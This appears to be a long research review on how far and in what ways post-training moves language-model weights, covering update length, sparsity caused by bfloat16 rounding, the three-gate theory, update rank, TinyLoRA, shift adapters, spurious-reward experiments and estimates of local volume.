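OLMo 2 1B is especially useful because the Allen Institute for AI released the model after each stage of post-training. Altaf first compared the SFT version with the main release of the base model and found a cosine of 0.00, so they were no more alike than two unrelated sets of random numbers. The SFT version was apparently trained from a separately published midtraining checkpoint, with which it has a cosine of 0.995.

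SFT, which teaches the model to imitate good answers, moved the weights away from that checkpoint by 9.8% of their length. Preference optimisation with DPO then moved them by 0.4%, and reinforcement learning by 0.3%. The finished assistant is practically the same distance from the base model as the model was after SFT alone.

Much of the difference in size between the SFT and DPO updates may come from the training settings, so DPO's smaller update may not mean that learning preferences needs only a tiny change. In Altaf's own experiments on Qwen2.5 0.5B, SFT took 1,840 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). DPO took 570 steps at a quarter of that rate. Multiplying steps by rate gives DPO about a thirteenth of the total movement available to SFT. Its actual update was between a seventh and an eighth as long as SFT's.

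Altaf also trained a second DPO model after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and the model trained on scrambled labels did so 51% of the time, which is chance. Both updates had a length of 1.37 in raw units, so in this case the length of an update doesn't show whether the model learned any preferences.

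### Is alignment training gentler than other training?

Updates from different kinds of training are easiest to compare when the runs start from the same model and have the same length. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B separately on instructions with good answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. The runs used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens.

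| Training text | Length of update, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Length of update, SmolLM2 360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Python code | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Python code, as many steps as for instructions | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia with scrambled words | 12.3 | 20.8 |

Instruction tuning moved the weights slightly less than training on Wikipedia did. It moved them more than training on code did, but not once the code run had as many steps. The models were small and the runs were short, at about five million tokens each, and the instruction runs trained only on the answers while the others trained on every token. Still, nothing in these results suggests that alignment data moves the weights unusually little. Post-training updates seem to be small mainly because post-training is short and uses small steps.

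The specialists fit this explanation. They trained on far more data than the assistants, and their distance from the base model was between 89% and 156% of the base model's length. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* tests whether such models are still close to the base in a more practical sense. It moves a model's blocks in a straight line from their post-trained values to their base values and measures the prediction error on Wikipedia text along the way. For four assistants with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the error never rose above its starting point. For the 1.5-billion-weight Coder and Math models, it rose by 6.7 and 7.8 nats per token, which is enough to make the model useless. But Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary assistant, also failed the test, with a rise of 2.7 nats. The test apparently leaves the post-trained input and output layers in place while the blocks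 change, so part of the rise may come from a mismatch between those layers and the blocks.

Full pre-training starts from random numbers and should move the weights at least as far as these specialists moved. If training leaves no trace of the random start, the finished weights are at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the distance between them is more than 100% of the finished weights' length. On that assumption, SFT in OLMo 2 moved the weights less than a tenth as far as earlier training did, and DPO and reinforcement learning each moved them less than a two-hundredth as far. These fractions are estimates, because trained weights may keep some of their starting direction, which would make the distance covered in earlier training shorter.

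### A short distance can matter a great deal

A relative update size of 10% is large enough to destroy a model. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3 0.6B and added random noise to each weight matrix, with the same length as that matrix's real post-training update (a relative size of 12.7% overall). Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update produced an assistant that scores 64.5%. Some of the noisy models' failures were answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, but only 7–8% of the answers they finished were right.

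Weights can also move far without changing behaviour, as with the shuffled hidden units in Section 1. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports such a shuffle in one block of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The block's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, while the cosine between its shuffled matrices and those of the assistant dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. Distance in parameter space is thus a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. The measurements do show that post-training stays geometrically close to the base model and moves in a rather special direction.

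The distance a model moves in post-training can also differ from the distance it needs to move. When Altaf shrank the whole Qwen3 0.6B update by about a quarter, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.4 percentage points. Shrinking it by about a third seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by about 3 points, though with only 198 questions the drop could be chance. The best length for the update appears to depend on the task.

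### Does reinforcement learning leave most weights alone?

An update can also be small if it changes few of the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define broadly to include DPO and similar methods. Some of the models were trained on human preferences and others on mathematics. They report that this training changed only about 5–30% of the weights, though all of them were free to change, while SFT changed 85–94%. Only 14% changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

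They then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an online method called PRIME, and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or slightly better (72.2% against 69.8% on a maths test for PRIME). More than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals to within 0.00001, and all of them did to within 0.0001. The match to within 0.0001 is weak evidence of similarity, because if training moves most weights by less than that, the starting model would match the originals nearly as well.

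Mukherjee and colleagues' count of changed weights depends on a similar tolerance. They treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is a large difference for a very small weight. Their appendix repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. For one 7-billion-weight model trained with a preference method called KTO, the share of unchanged weights falls from 96% to 72%, so the changed share rises sevenfold, from 4% to 28%. For a model trained on maths with PPO, the unchanged share falls from 81% to 52%. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight maths model, it barely changes.

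Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights, treating two stored weights as equal only if they were identical. In twelve models trained with verifiable rewards, mostly on maths and code, 36–92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% in three models trained with SFT. The contrast is therefore real in the files that developers publish, but it is much less clear that reinforcement learning causes it.

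Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT can also leave most weights unchanged. When they fine-tuned a maths model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they ran DPO on answers unlike those the model would have written, only about 7% did. They concluded that how many weights change depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model already produces, since a model that already gives the text a high probability has little to adjust. The KL divergence penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without).

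### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues propose a different account, the three-gate theory, in which each step of reinforcement learning is subject to three successive limits, or gates. The first gate limits how far the model can move, the second limits which directions it moves in, and the third limits which of the movements show up in the stored weights.

Reinforcement learning has no outside text to imitate, so each step moves the model toward a reweighted version of itself. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K. Some algorithms have no explicit KL penalty, but they usually clip each step, which has a similar effect.

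A limit on outputs becomes a limit on weights through a standard approximation. For a small update Δ,

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that records how strongly the outputs react when the weights move in each direction. This sensitivity is the "curvature" in the theory. If it is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the length of the step obeys

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately.

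Cutting the allowed K to a quarter halves the largest possible step. The bound covers only one step, and thousands of steps can add up to a large distance. It is also loose when μ is close to zero, meaning that the weights can move far with little effect on the outputs.

**Low-curvature directions.** Within a fixed KL budget, the weights can move further in directions with lower curvature. By the formula above, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature allows a step ten times as long. Pre-training leaves each weight matrix with a main structure of some directions that carry much of the model's function, alongside many that carry little. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning therefore moves the weights along the less sensitive directions and leaves the main structure intact, whereas SFT, which trains the model to imitate someone else's text, changes the main structure as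 well.

They support this with general theorems, according to which a short update can change the strongest directions of a matrix only slightly. But the theorems apply to any short update, including random noise, so evidence that reinforcement learning disproportionately moves the weights in insensitive directions has to come from experiments.

**Numerical precision.** Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, and a weight must move by more than half the gap, about 0.00006, to round to a different value.

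Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning, and with the usual optimiser a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the training program holds its only copy of the weights in bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 stays where it is, because each step of 0.000001 is rounded away. Many programs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy during training and rounding it only when they use or save the model. Small steps can then add up, and about 61 in the same direction are enough to change the rounded value.

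But if the steps go up and down at random, a thousand of them typically carry a weight only about √1000, or 32, step lengths from where it began. That is 0.000032, about half the distance needed to change the stored value, so the stored value will be unchanged about 95% of the time. In those cases, a comparison of the two files will show no change even though the weight moved a thousand times.

For a weight near 0.001, the gap is sixteen times narrower, and the same thousand steps leave the stored value unchanged only about 10% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.00002, as in Altaf's SFT runs, a weight near 0.02 stays the same only about 8% of the time. Real training steps are not random, so these calculations are illustrations. But in them, a difference in step size alone produces something close to the reported contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT.

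### How well does the theory hold up?

The evidence for the precision gate is strong. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity (the large share of unchanged weights) disappeared. They also cite another group's work, in which most of it disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. Altaf found the effect by accident. In a first round of fine-tuning runs, which stored the weights in bfloat16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. In the later runs, which stored them in 32 bits, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. The OLMo 2 release also shows traces of the effect. In its DPO update, 39% of the entries are exactly zero, as are 52% in its reinforcement learning update and almost none in its SFT update.

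Reinforcement learning therefore changes few weights in the stored files, though the training signal probably reached many more. This is useful because the changes to a model can be sent as a compact list, but it doesn't show that most weights had nothing to do with the new behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding only amplifies an underlying tendency for training to change certain parts of the network. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In the block they examined, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar agreement between runs. Rounding alone would produce some of this overlap. The chance figure assumes that all weights are equally likely to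 change, but with rounding, small weights change visibly in every run and large ones in hardly any. The changed weights also form stripes along particular rows and columns, which rounding can explain only if some rows have smaller weights than others.

The evidence for the second gate has the same problem. Measuring curvature directly takes too much computation in a large model, so Zhu and colleagues used a stand-in called principal weights, which are the largest entries in a matrix after it has been reduced to its few strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance and low-magnitude weights more often, as the theory predicts. But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights, so training that moved all the weights equally could leave a similar pattern in the saved file.

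Two other experiments are more convincing. In the first, Zhu and colleagues rotated or shuffled parts of two layers of Qwen3 4B in ways that left the model's outputs unchanged, then trained it again. In those layers, the positions of the weights that training changed now matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while in the untouched layers they still matched. The pattern therefore comes from the particular weights that pre-training produced and not from the network's design, although the experiment doesn't show whether curvature or the size of the weights is responsible. In the second, they froze some of the weights and trained the rest. Training only the principal half made the least progress of the selections they tried, while training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour non-principal and small ones, did almost as well as training them all.

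The comparison with SFT is less secure. Reinforcement learning barely rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices, and SFT rotated them much more, even in a pair of 14-billion-weight models with similar maths scores. But models with similar scores can have updates of different lengths, and a longer update should rotate these directions more. Showing that the two methods differ in direction would require comparing updates of equal length. Zhu and colleagues found the same small rotations in models trained to use tools and in two trained on human preferences, so the result isn't limited to maths and code.

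### Why rank needs a noise baseline

An update can also be simple by having low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, and researchers often treat low rank as a sign of a small, targeted change. Fine-tuning with LoRA forces the update to have low rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates made without this restriction reach 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank, even though they change few entries.

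The two findings are compatible because a matrix can have few non-zero entries and still have full rank. For example, if a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has non-zero entries everywhere on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, only 0.02% of its 16.8 million entries are non-zero, but its rank, the number of independent directions it spans, is 4,096, the maximum possible.

Random noise also has full rank, so a count of directions has to exclude those too weak to matter. Altaf tried excluding any direction with less than 1% of the strength of the strongest. By this measure, an SFT update to Qwen2.5 0.5B used 97.3% of the available directions. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which contains no learning, used 99.6%. On its own, the first figure would suggest that fine-tuning spreads over nearly all the available directions, much as noise does.

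The SFT update is nearly full-rank, but its stable rank shows that it is far from random. Stable rank is the update's energy (the sum of the squared strengths of all its directions) divided by the squared strength of the strongest direction, so it is low when a single direction dominates. As a share of the maximum, it was 0.097 for the SFT update and 0.436 for noise. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy, against 0.6% in noise. The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that holds most of the energy.

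The tail also makes these updates hard to compress. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* approximates the updates of three Qwen2.5 assistants with low-rank matrices, allowing an error of at most 5%. In 87 of 88 blocks, these matrices contained more numbers than the block itself. However, a less precise copy of an update may still keep its benefits.

For very short updates, rounding error can account for much of the tail. Altaf estimated the strongest direction that rounding error alone could create. In OLMo 2, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than that. Mukherjee and colleagues measured rank on models stored in the same 16-bit format, so rounding error may also explain part of their "nearly full-rank" result.

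An update's shape can differ clearly from noise without having anything to do with alignment. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, training on instructions, Wikipedia and code produced updates with almost the same stable rank (0.097, 0.093 and 0.094). DPO gave almost the same value whether the preferences were real or half of them were swapped. The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia with its words scrambled, which Altaf could not explain.

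In 2025, Wu and colleagues measured the "effective rank" of the whole weight matrix instead of the update. They found that post-training hardly changes it and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf examines this argument. In Qwen3 0.6B, post-training changes the effective rank by only 0.13%, but the random noise that cut the same model's maths score from 59.5% to about 5% changed it by only 0.5%. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether an update improves the model or ruins it.

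## How few adjustable numbers are enough?

The updates in released models spread over nearly every available direction, but that may only be because ordinary fine-tuning lets every weight change, whether or not the task requires it. To find out how many adjustable numbers a task requires, researchers freeze most of a model, let training adjust a small set of numbers, and measure how much of the usual improvement remains. Nearly all of these experiments concern task adaptation, mainly classification, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. A few train a style of answering, such as replying in French, which is closer to alignment but still far from refusing dangerous requests.

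### Training inside a random slice

The idea that fine-tuning needs few numbers goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of training a model's D weights directly, they trained a short vector z of d numbers and computed the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pre-trained weights and P is a projection that they drew at random before training and never changed. When z is zero, the model is the pre-trained one. Each number in z moves all the weights at once by fixed random amounts, so training can only reach points on a d-dimensional slice through the pre-trained model.

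They varied d and took the smallest value that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning as their estimate of the intrinsic dimension. For example, if full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. The estimate is an upper bound, because a better slice than a random one might need fewer numbers.

RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Stored at 32 bits each, those numbers take up less than a kilobyte. The model needed 774 on QQP, a similar test with pairs of questions and about a hundred times as many training examples. These figures come from a version of the method that uses some of the numbers to set a separate scale for each layer. Without those scales, the model needed 322 numbers on MRPC.

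Section 1 argued that a low-dimensional subspace is interesting only if somebody chose it before training. A random slice passes that test, and its success suggests that there are a great many good models around the pre-trained one. In a room, a random line will almost certainly miss a given thread but may well hit a given wall. In general, a flat slice can be expected to meet the set of good models only if the dimensions of the two add up to at least D, the dimension of the whole space. If 207 dimensions are enough, the set of good models has about 207 fewer dimensions than the full 355 million. This is a rule of thumb, because the set is curved and a slice can miss it.

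The 90% bar is more lenient than it sounds. MRPC has two possible answers, so a model that always gives the more common one is right at least half the time. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the bar is 81%. Reaching it from 50% takes 31 of the 40 points that full fine-tuning gains, or about 78% of the improvement. The share is smaller if one answer is more common than the other, because the baseline is then higher.

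Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily as pre-training continued, even though pre-training used none of the tasks' data, and it was consistently higher for harder tasks. Across a range of published models, larger ones needed fewer adjustable numbers. That comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in their pre-training, but both results support the idea that good pre-training makes a small change sufficient. The models in these experiments classify text rather than hold conversations, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's assistants.

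### From LoRA to thirteen numbers

LoRA is the version of this idea that developers use. The width of its two thin matrices sets the rank of the update. One matrix starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

LoRA trains both matrices, so training chooses the directions of the update as well as how far to move along them. Success with LoRA is therefore weaker evidence than success on a slice fixed beforehand. Even at rank 1, LoRA also has about 3 million adjustable numbers for Llama 3 8B.

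Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions of W, and each P is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Different weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole network can have as few as one adjustable number.

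Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Adjusting just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and adjusting 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and they report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. They suggest that training on written solutions makes the model absorb many irrelevant details, while a reward carries very little information, nearly all of it useful.

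The size of the 15-point gain is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores for this model. The untrained model's score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in a results table, where the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The same table gives 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-weight model. The table's baselines come from another group, which may have used different prompts or grading. If the untrained model can score 88% under suitable conditions, most of the 15 points may come from a change in the form of its answers.

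Harder problems leave more room for improvement. This table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, including GSM8K, after reinforcement learning on harder problems.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 numbers | 392 or 504 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 46.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
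| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | – | 43.7% | 52.8% | 59.5% |

For the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, training 13 numbers gives about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights, and training 196 gives 87%. The Math model, which is not an Instruct version, gets only 29% of its gain from 196 numbers. Thirteen numbers may be enough for the Instruct model partly because earlier post-training had already made much of the needed change, though the two models differ in other ways too.

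Larger models needed fewer adjustable numbers, as in the 2020 experiments. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and they hardly improved with fewer than five.

### Searching without gradients

Training normally uses gradients, which show how to adjust each number to improve the result. With only four numbers, a developer can do without them. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, used Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the language model's score at each setting of the numbers. Their program tries a setting, counts how many of 256 maths problems the language model solves, and fits a statistical model to predict the score at untried settings. It then uses those predictions to choose the next setting.

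With up to four numbers, this search did as well as GRPO or better, using about 30% of the training computation. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, tuning four numbers raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 10.3 points with the search and 6.9 with GRPO. Good settings in this small space are evidently not hard to find. But an ordinary LoRA with 81 million numbers gained 28.5 points, so four numbers were far from enough for the full improvement. The search's advantage faded at eight numbers, and the search fell behind GRPO at 64 and above.

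Kulkarni and colleagues' 2,098 training runs on ten models are a useful check on how widely TinyLoRA's results apply. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points with four or fewer adjustable numbers. On the Instruct models, neither method produced a gain distinguishable from noise, and even ordinary LoRA raised the Qwen Instruct model's MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a 15-point gain on GSM8K, but they fit the 88.2% baseline quite well. Kulkarni and colleagues graded every model with the same procedure, so their before-and-after comparisons are probably more reliable.

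### When the reward contains no information

The largest gains from tiny updates are in Qwen models. Those gains also need careful interpretation because, in 2025, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's maths models even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. On MATH-500, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

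A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the 21.4-point gain came from something already in the model or from the training procedure. It would therefore not be surprising if adjusting a few numbers could have a similar effect.

One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Another explanation is that clipping each training step amplifies behaviors the model already has, such as working through a problem in code.

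*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises a different effect, in which updates with random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Its experiments used training problems that do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen's training data. This addresses the worry about contaminated training problems, but a model that has memorised the MATH-500 test will still do well on it.

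Memorised test problems can't be the full explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of maths problems, with an instruction to solve the problem and show its reasoning, and assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the random tokens had no instruction with them. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Apparently the instruction draws out useful behaviour, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

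None of this proves that TinyLoRA's gains have the same cause. A direct check would train the 13 numbers with random rewards and see how much of the improvement remains, but Morris and colleagues don't report doing this. They suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the model and that training may only change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

### One push for every input

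Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked inside LoRA updates to see what they do. As a model reads text, each layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. Suppose that the hidden state z(x) reaches a weight matrix when the model reads input x. A LoRA update ΔW adds ΔW z(x) to that matrix's output, and if μ is the average hidden state over many inputs, this splits exactly into two parts:

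ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ).

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. The varying part should matter most if fine-tuning teaches new computations, but the same change might work for every input if fine-tuning only selects a task the model can already do.

The researchers trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. Their 26 benchmarks included 17 multiple-choice and classification tasks, four styles (French, pirate talk, a grumpy critic, bullet points), and three simple transformations, such as returning the last word of the input. The last two were arbitrary rules that no model could have learned in pre-training: a letter cipher, and a table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter. The next table shows how much of LoRA's gain remained when they kept only the shared part, and when they removed it.

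| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 styles | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary rules | 74% | 26% |

The shared part did worst on the arbitrary rules, as the selection claim predicts. It kept 84% of the gain on the cipher but only 64% on the lookup table.

For the 17 tasks, the evidence that LoRA depends on the shared part is weaker. Removing it still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. The result also depends on how one computes μ. Gröger and colleagues averaged over the last token of each input. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the shared part kept 70% of the gain and the remainder kept 93%, which reverses their order. The update seems to contain two overlapping solutions, either of which can produce most of the gain.

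They also found that LoRA moves the hidden states of different inputs in nearly the same direction. On the tasks, the average cosine to the shared direction was 0.91. But a LoRA with random, untrained weights had a cosine of 0.84, so most of this agreement probably arises because the hidden states of different inputs are already similar.

Gröger and colleagues ran a more direct test by training the shared push by itself. Their "shift adapter" adds one learned vector to the hidden state after each layer, identical for every input. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it trains about 43,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks and 18 models was 0.620 before training, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the shift adapter. The two methods also tended to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that one method newly got right, the other also got 82% right, compared with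 51% expected by chance.

The vector is the same for every input, but its effect varies because the frozen layers above combine it with information from the input. Any computation that distinguishes one question from another must then come from the original model. The shift adapter is therefore better evidence for the selection claim than LoRA, which can make a different adjustment for each input.

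The strength of the evidence depends on what the tasks required. About a third of the total gain came from two tasks that involve sorting texts by topic. On one of them, DBpedia, accuracy rose from 51% to 98.5%, while on medical exam questions it rose only from 51% to 54%. A model may be able to interpret an article correctly but not match it to the label the test uses. The tasks also require little capacity, since raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed average accuracy by only 0.003.

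Training all the weights gave a lower score, 0.718, but the comparison is doubtful because those runs used the 16-bit format whose rounding can erase small training steps (Section 3).

These results do not depend on earlier instruction tuning, unlike most of the TinyLoRA results. On three base models without it, the shift adapter raised the score from 0.592 to 0.748, and LoRA raised it to 0.743.

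Gröger and colleagues also applied the shift adapter to 15 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, it already raised accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science and exam questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until some point after 105 billion tokens. By 449 billion, the adapter improved performance on 16 of the 17 tasks. Once pre-training was complete, accuracy with the adapter was practically the same for the base model (0.74) and after each stage of post-training (0.73). For these tasks, then, the ability that the adapter brought out came from pre-training.

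### Enough is not the same as used

These experiments all show that some small change is enough for a task, but not that ordinary training makes such a change. Several signs suggest that it often doesn't.

Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices again without the limit on rank. The models learned the styles and transformations about as well as with LoRA, but the updates had a high rank, and on the styles the shared part alone kept 69% of the gain, compared with 87% with LoRA. Without the limit, training uses more directions and relies somewhat less on the simple solution.

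TinyLoRA is an even clearer case because it changes each matrix only within its two strongest directions, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly leaves those directions alone. Both methods can improve a model's maths, so different changes to the matrices must be able to produce good models.

Examples in the prompt seem to work differently from LoRA. They also shift the model's hidden states, but their average shift is almost at right angles to LoRA's. Their effect depends more on the particular input. On the styles, the part shared across inputs kept 64% of the gain, compared with 87% for a LoRA trained alongside.

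A count of adjustable numbers can also make a change look simpler than it is. The 13 numbers in TinyLoRA work only together with the original weights and a set of fixed random matrices.

### Where low rank falls short

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 pairs of prompts and answers or about 20 billion tokens of continued pre-training. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new skill but kept more of their earlier abilities. After 20 billion tokens of code, the score for earlier abilities was 0.617 with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After the same kind of training on maths, the two scores were almost equal (0.616 and 0.613). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) cites studies in which LoRA had trouble matching full fine-tuning on code generation and long-form writing.

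LoRA may forget less than full fine-tuning largely because of how learning rates were chosen. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces the 2024 pattern when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best. When lower rates were allowed, full fine-tuning could beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting in the paper's experiments, which include GPT-2, an old and small model. If this holds for larger models, limiting how far the weights move protects earlier abilities at least as well as limiting how many numbers can change.

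The AI company Thinking Machines Lab is more optimistic about LoRA for post-training. Its 2025 *LoRA Without Regret* argues that a model needs its trillion or so weights to absorb pre-training data, but that using that many to store an update from a far smaller dataset seems wasteful. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the work, correctly configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Morris and colleagues add that rank 1 was enough in the same work.

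According to a reader's notes by chrisg777, LoRA works for small and medium datasets and for reinforcement learning, where its limited capacity doesn't matter. It does worse with large training batches, and developers should apply it to the feed-forward layers as well as to attention. These conditions may explain much of the apparent disagreement with the 2024 results, since 20 billion tokens of code is a lot of new material for a small adapter to hold.

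Gröger and colleagues measured the capacity limit with made-up lookup tables. A shift adapter trained on a table of 250 entries answered 205 correctly. With 500 entries it answered only 115 correctly, so overloading the adapter lost entries it could otherwise have held. A rank-1 LoRA, which has many more adjustable numbers, answered 95% of the 500 correctly. A shift adapter trained on only 8 of the 26 letters in their smaller table correctly answered 28% of questions about those letters and 0.1% of questions about the rest. On the styles, training on 8 examples gave 59% of the gain from training on 80, even though the test used new instructions. Eight examples can point a model towards a style it can already produce, but every entry in an arbitrary table has to be in the training data and takes up room in the update.

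## How common are improved models near the pre-trained weights?

Training only a few numbers can produce an improved model, but training is a directed search and may find one that is very rare. To learn how rare improved models are, researchers change the weights at random and count how many of the resulting models are better. "Measure" here literally means a share of the possible settings of the weights. The counts below concern task adaptation, mostly maths. One study of how much random change a model can withstand also tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

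### The odds of drawing a trained network at random

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how likely randomly drawn weights are to behave like a given trained model. The weights are drawn from the initialisation distribution, the bell-shaped distribution that developers use to set a network's starting weights. A network counts as behaving like the trained model if its average KL divergence from that model is below 0.01 nats. The model's local volume is the probability of drawing a network from the region around it where this holds.

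Nobody could find that region by drawing networks, so Scherlis and Belrose measure it from the inside. They start at the trained weights, pick a random direction, and search by repeated halving for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the limit. If the straight line from the trained weights to every point of the region stays inside it, its volume in D dimensions is

volume = constant × average of r^D over all directions.

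In some directions the behaviour never changes, so r is infinite and so is the ordinary volume. Scherlis and Belrose instead add up the initialisation probability along each line, which gives a total of at most one.

Even a large sample of directions usually gives far too small a volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 10 units along the other half. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit how far the region extends in that direction, so almost every measurement is about 1.4 units. A ball of the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2. With 31 million dimensions, the estimate would be too small by a factor of about 10^(11 million). The rare directions that would correct the average lie along the long axes, and no feasible sample contains them.

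To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions, in which behaviour changes slowly, more often than others. They then divide each measurement by a factor that compensates for the extra sampling. They guess which directions are flat from the record of recent gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for every weight.

For Pythia 31M, a base model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^(360 million). A probability of one half corresponds to one bit, and each factor of 10 to about 3.32 bits, so this is about 1.2 billion bits.

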